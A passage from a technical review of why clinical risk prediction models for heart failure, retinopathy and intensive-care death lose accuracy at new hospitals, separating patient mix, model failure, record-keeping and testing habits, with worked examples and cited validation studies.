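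For a direct test, a team would use one large source of records to build three models that predict one outcome, such as heart failure within a year: a pretrained model, a regression with about ten inputs, and a second regression without the inputs that depend most on local habits. The team would then run all three, unchanged, on the same patients at 20 or more hospitals and report ranking and calibration. The OHDSI network could make this practical, since its members already share a data format. Twenty hospitals would be about enough to distinguish a model whose AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.03 across hospitals from one with the registry's average of 0.055, provided each hospital had enough cases to keep chance error small.

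The team would next update each model on the records of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 local patients, and test it on later patients at the same hospital. If the pretrained model kept its lead before any local training, developers would have good reason to say that it works elsewhere. If the lead disappeared but came back after training on a few hundred local patients, pretraining would be a way to build local models with little data, and hospitals would still have to test them. TRisk's results in Boston look more like the second outcome, although fine-tuning there took thousands of patients.

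## How much of the fall comes from a different mix of patients

A model can rank patients less well at a new hospital even when every risk it predicts there is correct. In the invented system A, 1,000 people had each of four predicted risks (1%, 5%, 10% and 20%), all the predictions were right, and the AUROC was 0.74. Suppose a clinic sees only 2,000 people with a risk of 5% and 2,000 with a risk of 10%. The predictions are still right, with 100 cases in the first group and 200 in the second, but the AUROC is only 0.59 because the clinic has none of the easy comparisons between people at 1% and people at 20%.

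Refitting would not help this clinic, because the model's weights are already correct. Only new inputs that distinguish between similar patients would improve the ranking. The right remedy therefore depends on whether a published fall in accuracy comes from the patients or from the model.

### Why a narrower range of patients lowers the AUROC

For a rare disease, the size of the effect depends mainly on s, the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, and the log-odds of people who stay well follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. When the disease is rare, these people are almost the whole population. The AUROC then follows in four steps:

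1. At log-odds x, there are e^x people who get the disease for each person who stays well. The curve for people who get the disease is therefore the curve for people who stay well, multiplied by e^x and rescaled.
2. Multiplying a bell curve by e^x produces another bell curve with the same standard deviation, moved up by s². People who get the disease have average log-odds of m + s².
3. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the difference between their log-odds averages s² and has a standard deviation of s√2.
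4. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(s²/(s√2)), or Φ(s/√2).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. With s = 1.2, the AUROC is Φ(0.85), or 0.80. With s = 0.8, it is Φ(0.57), or 0.71. The model has the same weights and gives correct risks in both populations, but its AUROC is 0.09 lower in the second because that population is less varied.

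Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived this formula and found in simulations that it was very accurate for AUROCs up to a limit somewhere between 0.80 and 0.90. They also tested it on 9,298 people admitted to Ontario hospitals with a heart attack. For a 33-input model of death within 30 days, the formula gave an AUROC of 0.855, and the actual AUROC was 0.853. For age alone, it gave 0.790 against an actual 0.759, because it assumes that age varies as much among people who die as among people who survive. A version without that assumption gave 0.760.

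Larger datasets show the same pattern. In 2016, Riley and colleagues described a study of a coronary heart disease model whose C-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. They also found that QRISK2 ranked patients less well in general practices with older patients and more smokers. This could be because the patients in those practices are more alike, or because predictors matter less in such populations.

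### Separating patient mix from model failure

The model-based C-statistic is the AUROC that a model would have at a new site if all its predicted risks there were right. Calculating it requires the predicted risks but no outcomes. For each pair of patients, the tester works out the chance that the one with the higher predicted risk gets the disease and the other does not, and the chance of the reverse. Adding these up over all pairs gives:

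model-based C = sum of chances in the right order / sum of chances in either order

The 0.59 in the opening example is a model-based C-statistic. The gap between it and the original C-statistic measures the effect of patient mix. Any further gap between it and the actual C-statistic comes from the model's weights being wrong for the new patients.

*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a model that predicts death after brain injury. The team built the model on 1,716 patients at 19 European hospitals, where its expected C-statistic was 0.85. For 3,135 patients at 36 hospitals outside Europe, the expected C-statistic was 0.83 if the predicted risks were right, and 0.78 after the team adjusted them to fit local outcomes. Patient mix therefore explained about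 0.02 of the 0.07 fall.

The corrected version is also more accurate when each hospital has few patients. In simulations with 200 patients per hospital, its typical error was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for an ordinary C-statistic, because it also uses data from the other hospitals. But this makes unusual hospitals look more average than they are.

Nakao's team did not publish model-based C-statistics for FIND-HF, but the bell-curve formula gives rough estimates. If the calibration slope at a new site is b, the AUROC there is Φ(b × s/√2). We can solve for s using the published AUROC and slope, then calculate the model-based C-statistic as Φ(s/√2).

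| Records | AUROC in development | Expected from patient mix alone | Actual AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPRD GOLD, Britain | 0.786 | 0.74 | 0.722 |
| JMDC claims, Japan | 0.786 | 0.70 | 0.728 |
| Epic Cosmos, United States | 0.786 | 0.82 | 0.784 |

By this estimate, patient mix accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in GOLD, which fits the older and apparently narrower age range there. In Japan, patient mix alone would have lowered the AUROC more than it fell, but the inputs separated patients better than the model's weights implied. The American result probably combines a more varied population with weaker links between the inputs and the disease, which together make the model look perfectly transportable. These figures are approximate because most of FIND-HF's inputs are yes-or-no codes, so its log-odds will not follow a bell curve exactly.

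The same calculation for the British model of retinopathy progression gives a C-statistic of about 0.76 in Glasgow, slightly above the 0.74 in its development data. Although most of Glasgow's patients were at the same stage of disease, the model must have given them widely different risks. Its actual C-statistic of 0.55 is therefore due much more to wrong weights than to a narrow mix of patients.

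Refitting a model at the new site shows how accurate it can be there. When Haider's team updated the model in Glasgow, the new version scored 0.12 higher there than the original, but it still ranked Glasgow's patients less well than the original had ranked the patients it was built on. Refitting cannot show whether such a shortfall comes from patients being more alike or from predictors mattering less locally, so it works best alongside the model-based C-statistic. It also needs enough local cases to avoid overfitting.

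### A model that tells two populations apart

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, proposed measuring how much the development and test populations differ and using that to interpret the original model's accuracy in the test data. To measure the difference, testers build a second model, the membership model, which uses the original model's inputs and the outcome to predict whether each patient came from the development data or the test data. If the membership model's C-statistic is near 0.5, it cannot distinguish the two groups, and the test provides little evidence about transportability.

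The team tried this on a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. They built it using data from 1,295 primary care patients. Its inputs were seven patient characteristics and the result of a D-dimer blood test.

| Patients | C-statistic of membership model | C-statistic of clot model | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | – | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
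| Test 1, primary care (791) | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Test 2, primary care (1,028) | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Test 3, hospital care (1,756) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The clot model ranked patients better in the two populations that differed more from the one used to develop it. Predicted log-odds were more spread out in those two populations, so a higher C-statistic was expected. A researcher who had run only test 3 could have concluded that the model was better than its developers had reported, but much of the gain may have come from more varied patients.

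Patient mix cannot explain why the model overestimated risk in Test 1. The predicted log-odds had almost the same average and spread as in the development data, but the true odds of a clot were about 0.6 times the predicted odds. If the patients had differed only in the model's inputs, its predicted risks would still have been right on average. Something outside those inputs must have differed, such as which patients doctors suspected of having a clot.

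The membership model also has weaknesses. It counts every difference between populations, even those that hardly affect the ranking. For example, nobody in test 2 took oral contraceptives, compared with 10% of the development patients. Testers also need individual records from both places, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of their model's log-odds, which would let others compare the spread without the records. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* (2025) still used the method, applying it to models of sick leave.

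### Tests on trial volunteers

The Tufts team has made the largest attempt to separate patient mix from model failure. *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports the team's 158 external validations of 104 models, using patients from publicly available clinical trials. The models covered heart failure, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and similar emergencies) and the risk of heart disease in healthy people. The team started with 674 models but could not test most of them, usually because the trials had not collected the necessary inputs.

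Clinical experts compared each pair of populations without knowing the model's original C-statistic. They called a pair "related" if they found no clinically relevant differences in entry criteria, setting or patient characteristics, and "distantly related" otherwise. The table gives medians.

| Tests | Original C-statistic | Model-based C-statistic | Actual C-statistic | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
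| All (158) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Related (57) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Distantly related (101) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to a narrower patient mix and half to model failure. Based on the medians, the share from patient mix appears larger, since 0.08 of the 0.12 fall is between the original and model-based C-statistics. The two calculations may differ because only 111 of the tests had an original C-statistic to compare with. Patient mix seems to account for between half and two-thirds of the fall.

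The typical model lost 30% of its advantage over guessing in related populations and 55% in distantly related ones. The model-based C-statistic was almost the same in both groups, so most of the extra loss probably came from weights that did not suit the new patients. The share of the fall due to patient mix also varied by disease. For acute coronary syndrome, the median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the model-based figure was 0.71, so patient mix explained nearly all of the fall. For heart failure and healthy people, patient mix and unsuitable weights contributed more equally.

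The predicted risks were also inaccurate. The average error was about half the average risk, or five percentage points where 10% of patients had the outcome. In 120 of the 132 tests that assessed calibration (91%), the model risked harm because its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one at some threshold between half and twice the outcome's frequency. The model did worse than these policies in only 8% of tests when the threshold equalled the outcome's frequency, but in 55% at half that frequency and 44% at twice that frequency.

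The 91% comes from a severe test, in which a model fails if it does worse at any threshold in a wide range, even one that no doctor would use. When Gulati and colleagues re-estimated every weight on the trial patients, 48% of the models still failed. They acknowledge that the criterion may be too pessimistic.

Trial volunteers are also an unusually narrow group, because trials often exclude people who are very frail or have other serious illnesses. Patient mix could therefore account for a smaller share of the fall in routine records. In a more varied population, it can even raise the AUROC, as it probably did for FIND-HF in the United States. The trials and models were mostly old, so the figures may not apply to current models.

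A Japanese study gives less support to the idea that models do better on patients similar to those they were built on. Iwakami, Nagai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal sampling in derivation studies was associated with improved discrimination*, applied 224 heart failure models to 3,452 people admitted to six hospitals with acute heart failure. The average C-statistic for death within 30 days was 0.64, the same as the median in the Tufts tests. Models did somewhat better if their original patients were close to the Japanese patients in age and sex, but these links were not statistically significant after the team corrected for 50 comparisons. Model performance was most clearly linked to how well the original study had described and carried out its recruitment.

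This is weak evidence that similarity is unimportant. The link with age was nearly as strong as the link with recruitment (standardised coefficients of −0.21 and 0.25), and the cutoff it missed was very strict. Only 69 patients died, and many of the models were designed to predict other outcomes or to predict over much longer periods. The study does show that patient mix in the test data is not the only influence on accuracy, because all the models were tested on the same patients, yet about a quarter scored below 0.6 and another quarter above 0.7.

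### Estimating accuracy before outcomes are known

A hospital can get some idea of how well a one-year heart failure model will do, without waiting a year for outcomes, by reweighting the patients in an earlier test to resemble its own. If people over 80 were 10% of the earlier patients but are 30% of the hospital's, each patient over 80 in the earlier test counts three times.

The earlier outcomes may also be incomplete. A patient who never had a heart scan may have undiagnosed heart failure, and patients who had one are not typical of the rest. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once:

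expected error at the new hospital = average over the earlier patients of [w(x) × D/π(x) × L]

L is the error in a patient's prediction. The weight w(x) is the frequency of patients with inputs x at the new hospital divided by their frequency in the earlier data. D is 1 if the patient's outcome is known and 0 if not, and π(x) is the share of patients with inputs x whose outcome is known. If people over 80 have a weight of 3 and outcomes are known for half of them, each one with a known outcome counts six times, because the weight is doubled to make up for the missing outcomes.

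A membership model that leaves out the outcome can supply w(x), because it estimates how likely a patient with given inputs is to come from each population. To estimate an AUROC, the hospital weights each pair of patients by the product of their two weights. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023), De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a related weighting to separate patient mix from model failure in tests where the outcomes are known.

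The formula rests on four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same inputs, those with known outcomes have the same risk as those without.
- Patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both places.
- Every kind of patient in the earlier data has some chance of a known outcome.
- Every kind of patient at the new hospital is reasonably common in the earlier data.

The hospital can check the last two at least partly, but the data available at this stage cannot confirm the first two.

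Simple reweighting can be unstable because a few patients with very large weights may dominate the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore also model the expected error for each kind of patient, average it over the new hospital's patients, and use the reweighted earlier patients to correct that average. They tested this method on American intensive care records, applying a model built at one hospital to three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one set of tests, they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals, while simple reweighting was clearly biased. At one hospital, the results were too uncertain to show which method was most accurate overall.

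They then used real laboratory results, including a blood marker of heart strain. Correcting for patient mix and missing outcomes changed the estimated error considerably at some hospitals. But patients who had not had the blood test had no outcome to compare with, so these results don't show whether the corrected estimates are right.

Hospitals often cannot obtain individual records from elsewhere. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposes a method that needs only summary statistics from the new hospital, such as its patients' average age and the share with atrial fibrillation. The model's owner weights its own patients until their statistics match the new hospital's, then measures the model's accuracy in the weighted group. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*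 (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) tests the method more widely.

The choice of statistics matters because two hospitals with the same average patient age can have very different patient mixes. Suppose a model uses only age, adds 0.07 to the log-odds for each year, and is correct everywhere. By the bell-curve formula, its AUROC is 0.72 where the standard deviation of age is 12 years and 0.62 where it is six. An estimate that matched only the average age would not account for this difference.

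Every version of reweighting fails when patients with the same inputs have a different risk in the new place. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, all the methods they compared became more biased as that difference grew. The problem is worst for calibration, because a model whose risks are right for every kind of patient in the earlier data will still look right after any reweighting. Weighting the British patients to resemble the Japanese ones would therefore have suggested that FIND-HF's risks were about right in Japan, when they were much too low.

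Estimates of how well a model will rank patients are more useful, though far from exact. For FIND-HF, the AUROCs expected from patient mix alone were off by 0.02 to 0.04. In GOLD and Japan, where the AUROC changed by about 0.06, these estimates were closer than assuming no change, but in the United States, where it barely changed, they were further off. A hospital could use such an estimate to reject a model that is likely to rank its patients poorly, but it would need local outcomes to check whether the predicted risks are right.

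## How much of the fall comes from the way records are made

The same entry in a health record often means different things at different hospitals, because it depends on what staff chose to measure, code and look for as well as on how ill the patient is. A model can therefore lose accuracy at a new site even if the patients there are exactly like those in its development data. Corrections for patient mix do not account for this loss, because they assume that an entry means the same thing at both hospitals.

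### The same predictor measured differently

Many heart failure scores use blood pressure, and two clinics can get quite different readings from the same person. Gästgivars, Ögren and colleagues (2026), in *Routine versus standardized blood pressure measurements*, compared two readings for each of 9,567 middle-aged Swedes, one from an ordinary primary care visit and the other, typically about three months later, from a screening programme whose nurses followed a set protocol. The ordinary systolic reading was 4.0 mmHg higher on average, but for about 95% of people the difference lay between −26.8 and 34.8 mmHg, which implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg.

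An invented model that predicts heart failure from systolic pressure alone shows what such noise can do. At site A, where nurses follow the protocol, people who stay well average 130 mmHg and people who develop heart failure average 146, with a standard deviation of 16 in each group. Site B has identical patients, but its hurried readings add a random error with a standard deviation of 16. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, write the bell-curve formula for the AUROC in a form that suits a single predictor:

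AUROC = Φ(difference between the two averages / √(sum of the two variances))

The AUROC at site A is Φ(16/√(256 + 256)), or 0.76. The random error at site B does not change the averages but doubles each variance to 512, so the AUROC there is Φ(16/√(512 + 512)), or 0.69.

The calibration slope falls too. The correct weight for each mmHg is the difference between the averages divided by the variance, which is 16/256 = 0.0625 at A and 16/512 = 0.031 at B. The model still uses A's weight at B, where it is twice the correct value, so its calibration slope there is 0.5. If 1% of people develop heart failure, a reading of 170 gives a predicted risk of 6.9% at both sites. That is correct at A, but the true risk at B is 2.7%.

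The effect is smaller when the model has other inputs. The second row of the table shows the result of adding age, if age separates the two groups as well as blood pressure does, is unrelated to blood pressure within each group, and is recorded equally accurately at both sites.

| Inputs | AUROC at A | AUROC at B | Calibration slope at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
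| Blood pressure and age | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The example probably exaggerates the noise, since the protocol readings had errors of their own and some people's blood pressure really changed between visits. But ordinary readings did predict illness much less well than protocol readings when Gästgivars and colleagues followed 19,720 people in Sweden for heart attack, stroke and heart failure. People at 140/90 or above had 2.11 times the rate of people below 120/80 when grouped by the protocol reading, but 1.43 times the rate when grouped by the ordinary reading. The second association is about half as strong as the first on the log scale, although some ordinary readings were up to 18 months older than the protocol readings, which would also weaken the association.

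Predicted risks can also be wrong when the new site measures more precisely than the development site. In 2019 simulations of a one-input model, Luijken and colleagues found that less precise readings at the new site lowered the average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.655, with a median calibration slope of 0.38, meaning the predicted risks were too spread out. More precise readings raised the AUROC from 0.655 to 0.745, but the median slope was about 3.1, so the predicted risks were far too close together. When both sites measured equally badly, the predicted risks stayed correct. A hospital that sees a higher AUROC than the developers reported therefore still needs to check calibration.

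A constant difference in blood pressure readings between sites changes patients' predicted risks but not their ranking. In the invented model, readings that are 4 mmHg too high raise everyone's predicted odds by 28%. *Absolute cardiovascular risk assessment using 'real world' clinic blood pressures* (2024) reports a larger real difference in 226 patients whose doctors had referred them to a blood pressure clinic. With the referring doctors' readings, the average Framingham risk was 10.4% and 40% of patients counted as high risk. With unobserved automated readings, the figures were 7.8% and 20%. The gap is probably wider than in ordinary practice because these patients had high readings to begin with.

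The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (Luijken, Wynants and colleagues, 2020). In each of its nine clinical examples, the patients stayed the same and only the way one input was measured changed. In one, family history of cancer included or excluded second-degree relatives. In another, a pregnancy hormone was measured in blood or urine. The change in C-statistic ranged from −0.08 to +0.08, the calibration slope from 0.50 to 1.67 and the calibration intercept from −0.70 to 1.43. Changing how one input is measured can therefore alter accuracy by as much as many published falls. But the team chose examples where two methods existed, none concerned heart failure or retinopathy, and the effect went in both directions, so the range does not show how much of the fall is typically due to measurement.

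### The same disease coded differently

How the outcome is defined can affect a model's reported accuracy as much as the inputs do. In an invented population of 10,000 people, 100 develop heart failure within a year. A model predicts exactly 100 cases and has an AUROC of 0.80 against the true diagnoses. Testers then count cases from the records in three ways.

| Definition of a case | True cases counted | False cases counted | Observed ÷ expected cases | AUROC |
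|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 80 | 40 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| Two codes on different days | 60 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Hospital admission | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

Every row uses the same model and the same patients. The AUROC with one code is low because the false cases are assumed to resemble healthy people, so the model can rank them no better than chance. It is high for admissions because the example assumes that the sickest patients are the easiest to identify, as was probably true when Nakao's team tested FIND-HF on Taiwanese admissions.

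Real definitions differ at least this much. *Higher fatty liver index is associated with increased risk* (2020), a Korean study, counted people as having heart failure after visits on two different days, one admission, or death with the diagnosis. *Heart failure hospitalization in patients with and without type 2 diabetes* (2026) required two codes and a heart failure drug, then tried looser rules on the same records. These found more patients and may have let in more wrong diagnoses, but under every rule people with diabetes were younger when they first had heart failure. A comparison between groups can therefore hold under a change of definition that would worsen a model's calibration. *A nationwide registry study on heart failure in Norway* (2022) found that estimates of new cases also vary with how far back researchers look for an earlier diagnosis.

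*Identification of heart failure hospitalization from NHS Digital data* (2024) compared three English code lists with expert judgement. Among 504 patients who had had a heart scan, the experts found ten with a heart failure admission. The published percentages imply that the narrowest list, applied only to main diagnoses, picked out 23 patients, of whom four were real cases. Including secondary diagnoses produced many more false cases. A tester who used these codes on these patients would have learned little about a model's accuracy. However, ten real cases are too few for a precise estimate, and false codes are more likely to outnumber true ones where the disease is rare. The earlier European review, in which most heart failure codes were correct, is a better guide to codes in general.

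A diagnosis code also may not show how well the diagnosis was confirmed. In *Prognosis, characteristics, and provision of care for patients* (2023), 87.3% of 95,262 English heart failure records did not give the type of heart failure. Those patients were less likely to have had an ultrasound scan of the heart or a natriuretic peptide test, a blood test for strain on the heart. A model tested on such records is partly predicting which patients doctors will give a heart failure code without confirming the diagnosis.

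For retinopathy, the same eye examination can produce different codes. A trial protocol, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (2025), lists the codes that match each screening result. A result that rules out anything worse than mild disease can be recorded as diabetes without complications or as diabetes with mild retinopathy. A model that predicts any retinopathy would count only the second code as a case. Some researchers check the codes by hand. *Role of Systemic Factors in the Progression to Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), for example, excluded patients whose code did not match their examination and images.

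Graded photographs avoid the coding step, but graders disagree too. In *Accuracy and reliability of retinal photo grading for diabetic retinopathy* (2017), the share of 244 photographs with signs of retinopathy ranged from 14% to 25%, depending on who graded them. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* (2022) reports that, before the training, local graders found about 42% of the cases in a British reference grading. The most senior group raised no false alarms. So if a perfectly calibrated model were tested against that group's grades, it would seem to predict more than twice as many cases as occurred, while its ranking of patients by risk might look almost unchanged.

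### No examination, no recorded disease

Both kinds of label exist only for patients who had an examination. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes who attend regularly and 1,000 who often miss appointments. Retinopathy affects 20% of the first group and 30% of the second, but 80% of the first group have an eye examination and only 40% of the second. The records will show 160 cases among regular attenders and 120 among the others. A model built on these records would associate missed appointments with a lower risk of retinopathy. In a health system that photographs everyone's eyes, it would wrongly rank the regular attenders as the higher-risk group.

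A change in screening can also affect calibration. If retinopathy was equally common in examined and unexamined patients, the rise in eye examinations in Los Angeles County from 2012 to 2019 would by itself have made recorded cases 1.7 times as common. A model from 2012 would then seem to predict too few cases in 2019, even if the disease had not become more common.

Heart failure can also go unrecorded. If FIND-HF had flagged the 31 people whose disease its developers found only by testing them, an ordinary validation against recorded diagnoses would have counted them all as false alarms. *Assessing the Impact of Computable Type 2 Diabetes Phenotypes* (2025) notes that a health system's own records may also lack admissions elsewhere, which may appear in insurance claims. The study predicted hospital use from both kinds of data and got similar results, which suggests that this gap does not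 always matter.

### Values missing for different reasons

A missing blood test can mean that the doctor saw no reason to order it, that the patient did not come, or that another laboratory holds the result. Patients' risk of disease differs depending on the reason, and how common each reason is varies from place to place.

For example, consider two hypothetical practices where 1% of patients develop heart failure. Doctors at practice A order a natriuretic peptide test only when they suspect the disease. They test 5% of patients, and 10% of those develop it, compared with about 0.5% of everyone else. Practice B tests everyone over 70, which is 30% of its patients, and 2% of those develop it. A model developed at practice A that uses only whether a patient was tested would have an AUROC of 0.73 there and 0.65 at B. Its average predicted risk at B would be 3.4%, more than three times the actual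 rate.

Filling in the missing test results does not solve this problem. A program that estimates them from tested patients will give untested patients at practice A values that are too high, because doctors there tested only people who seemed ill. The estimates at practice B would be wrong in a different way.

In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, an intensive care study, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals can differ both in how many patients lack a measurement and in how wrong the predictions are for those patients. They used a method that gives each patient a set of possible outcomes (death, survival or both) that should include the right one 90% of the time. Setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without a chosen measurement brought the actual rate closer to 90% when the team pooled the test hospitals. When they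 examined each American hospital separately, the benefit shrank for all three models, and for one of them the separate cut-offs made the results worse. One reason is that errors in opposite directions at different hospitals cancel out in pooled data. Pooling many hospitals may therefore hide faults that come from local testing habits.

### When testing habits become predictors

Some developers deliberately give the model the timing and frequency of tests, because frequent testing usually means that doctors are worried about the patient. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, call this pattern of contact between patients and the health service "clinical presence". They call a change in the pattern without a change in the patients' health a "clinical presence shift".

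The most detailed recent experiment is in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026). Pike trained models to predict death in hospital, using data from 7,762 intensive care patients at one Boston hospital. The models used three sets of inputs. The first was mainly the latest measurements, the second added trends and variability, and the third added how often and when staff took them. Pike then tested the models on later patients at the same hospital and on patients at 204 other American hospitals.

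| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital (21,682 patients) | AUROC, other hospitals (43,878 patients) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.058 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 | 0.051 |
| Latest values, trends and testing pattern | 0.876 | 0.818 | 0.058 |

The testing pattern added about 0.005 to the AUROC at the development site and nothing at other sites. By this comparison, it accounts for roughly an eighth of the fall in the fullest model's AUROC. The rest must have other causes, including differences in the patients and in how the hospitals recorded the values themselves.

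When Pike trained models on the multi-hospital data instead, the testing pattern improved predictions both at hospitals left out of training and in Boston, even with the training group cut to 7,762 patients. Training on records from many hospitals may have helped the model identify which patterns mean the same thing everywhere. But the two data sources also differ in patients and definitions, so the experiment cannot prove that the variety of hospitals was the reason.

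Pike also simulated a change in testing habits by deleting measurements from the multi-hospital records. With half the measurements gone, using the testing pattern no longer gave a clear benefit. With three-quarters gone, or with the final 12 hours missing, models that used the pattern did worse than models that did not. Retraining on records with the same random deletions restored the benefit, but the retrained models were less accurate on complete records. Because staff do not skip measurements at random, these tests show that the models are sensitive to such changes but do not measure how much accuracy they would lose in practice.

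Jeanselme and colleagues used a naturally occurring difference in testing at the same Boston hospital, where weekend patients who went on to do well had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. The team trained one version of each model on weekday admissions and another on an equal number of weekend admissions, then tested both on other weekend patients. The difference in C-index, a form of C-statistic for survival times, measures how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from weekday to weekend patients. A neural network that ignored the timing and absence of tests lost 0.016, while one that took them as inputs lost 0.011. The team's own design, which also predicts when the next tests will happen and which ones staff will order, lost 0.011 as well.

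The team concludes that ignoring testing habits makes models transfer less well. The evidence for this is weak because each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and a change from weekdays to weekends within one hospital is small compared with a move to another country. The results still count against the common assumption that leaving these habits out makes a model safer to use elsewhere. Two other intensive care studies from 2026, which Pike cites, gave less support for using them. One linked them to sepsis models transferring less well, and the other found that they added little to predictions of kidney injury.

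None of these experiments measures the effect in chronic disease. Intensive care staff take many measurements from everyone within hours, so an extra one is fairly weak evidence of what they suspect. In general practice, a single natriuretic peptide test in five years can indicate that a doctor already suspects heart failure. Practices also test for reasons unrelated to the individual patient, such as a yearly check for everyone with diabetes. Testing patterns could therefore improve a model's accuracy more where it was developed, and reduce it more elsewhere, than they do in intensive care. The effects are probably in the same direction in chronic disease, but the one-eighth figure should not be assumed to apply.

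### Removing the signal or modelling it

Removing information about testing patterns reduced the accuracy of Pike's models only slightly where they were developed and barely improved it elsewhere. Developers also can't remove this information completely, since even the latest HbA1c result depends on somebody having ordered the test. They can leave out test counts and the gaps between tests, but the other inputs still partly reflect testing habits.

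Leaving out the explicit signals seems the better default for a model that many unfamiliar practices will use, unless the training data come from many places with different habits. A health system that builds a model for its own patients has more reason to keep the signals, because it can track how often staff order each test and retrain the model when the rate changes. That change gives a warning long before the outcomes of a chronic disease are known. Learning to predict the tests, as Jeanselme's team did, is promising, but it needs a trial across health systems before anyone relies on it.

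### Measuring the share directly

To separate the effect of how records are made from other causes of the fall in accuracy, researchers would have to measure the same patients twice. Retinopathy would be the easier condition to start with. At a new site, a team could run an unchanged model on the ordinary records of 1,000 people with diabetes, using retinopathy codes as the outcome. The team would then measure every input again using the original site's protocol, photograph everyone's eyes and have the original graders read the photographs. Running the model on both sets of inputs and checking its predictions against both sets of outcomes would give four results.

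| | Outcome from local codes | Outcome from graded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs from ordinary records | Ordinary external validation | Effect of the outcome label removed |
| Inputs measured by protocol | Effect of input measurement removed | Both effects removed |

If the AUROC had fallen by 0.08 in the ordinary validation and the last cell recovered 0.03 of that, the way records are made would account for three-eighths of the fall. Patient mix cannot explain the difference because all four cells contain the same patients. If a quarter of the patients had retinopathy, the team would have 250 cases. A one-year heart failure model would need far more people, so testing for undiagnosed disease, as the FIND-HF team did, would be more practical.

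Simulation can estimate the effect of measurement differences without new data collection. In *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) propose taking the likely size of a measurement difference from published studies, adding it to existing validation data and recalculating the model's accuracy. They tested this on a model of six-year diabetes risk, replacing measured body mass index with values that imitated self-reported height and weight. The model ranked people by risk almost as well as before, but in the most extreme scenarios its predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high. Before the team corrected the model's average risk, it had predicted about twice as many cases as occurred, even though staff had apparently measured body mass index the same way as when the model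 was developed, so something other than this measurement caused the larger error in that model.

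## Whether the fall harms decisions and whether updating repairs it

A health service that uses a risk score has to choose a level of risk at which to act, such as offering a heart scan to everyone above 10%. Lower accuracy harms patients only if it leads to worse decisions about who gets the scan. Net benefit measures the quality of those decisions:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t/(1 − t)

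Here n is the number of people and t is the risk at which the service acts. True positives are flagged people who have or will get the disease, and false positives are flagged people who do not. The last part of the formula weights the false positives. A doctor who would scan at a risk of 10%, but no lower, accepts up to nine unnecessary scans to find one case, so each false positive counts as a loss of one ninth of a case (0.1/0.9).

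Suppose 50 of 1,000 people will develop heart failure and t is 10%. The table compares three versions of an invented model that rank everyone in the same order.

| Policy | People flagged | Cases among them | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with risks too high | 300 | 30 | 270 | 0 |
| Model with correct risks | 150 | 25 | 125 | 0.011 |
| Model with risks too low | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.007 |
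| Flag everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions have the same AUROC, but the version that overestimates risk scores 0.030 − 0.270/9 = 0, no better than flagging nobody. The correct version scores 0.025 − 0.125/9 = 0.011, equivalent to finding 11 cases per 1,000 people with no false alarms. The overestimating version flags 150 more people than the correct one, but only five of them are cases, too few to justify 145 unnecessary scans.

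Real results show the same thing. In a 2021 talk to the OHDSI network, Kent and Wessler presented tests of the American equations that doctors use to decide who should take a statin. At a three-year risk threshold of 2.25%, net benefit was positive in seven of ten databases, negative in two and not reported for one. In British general practice records, the AUROC was 0.732, but the average error in predicted risk was 1.5 times the actual frequency of heart attacks and strokes. The net benefit was −0.0013, equivalent to giving 56 of every 1,000 people an unnecessary statin and helping nobody. In an American claims database, the AUROC was lower (0.668), but the average error was a quarter of the actual frequency, and the net benefit was positive.

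### Four degrees of updating

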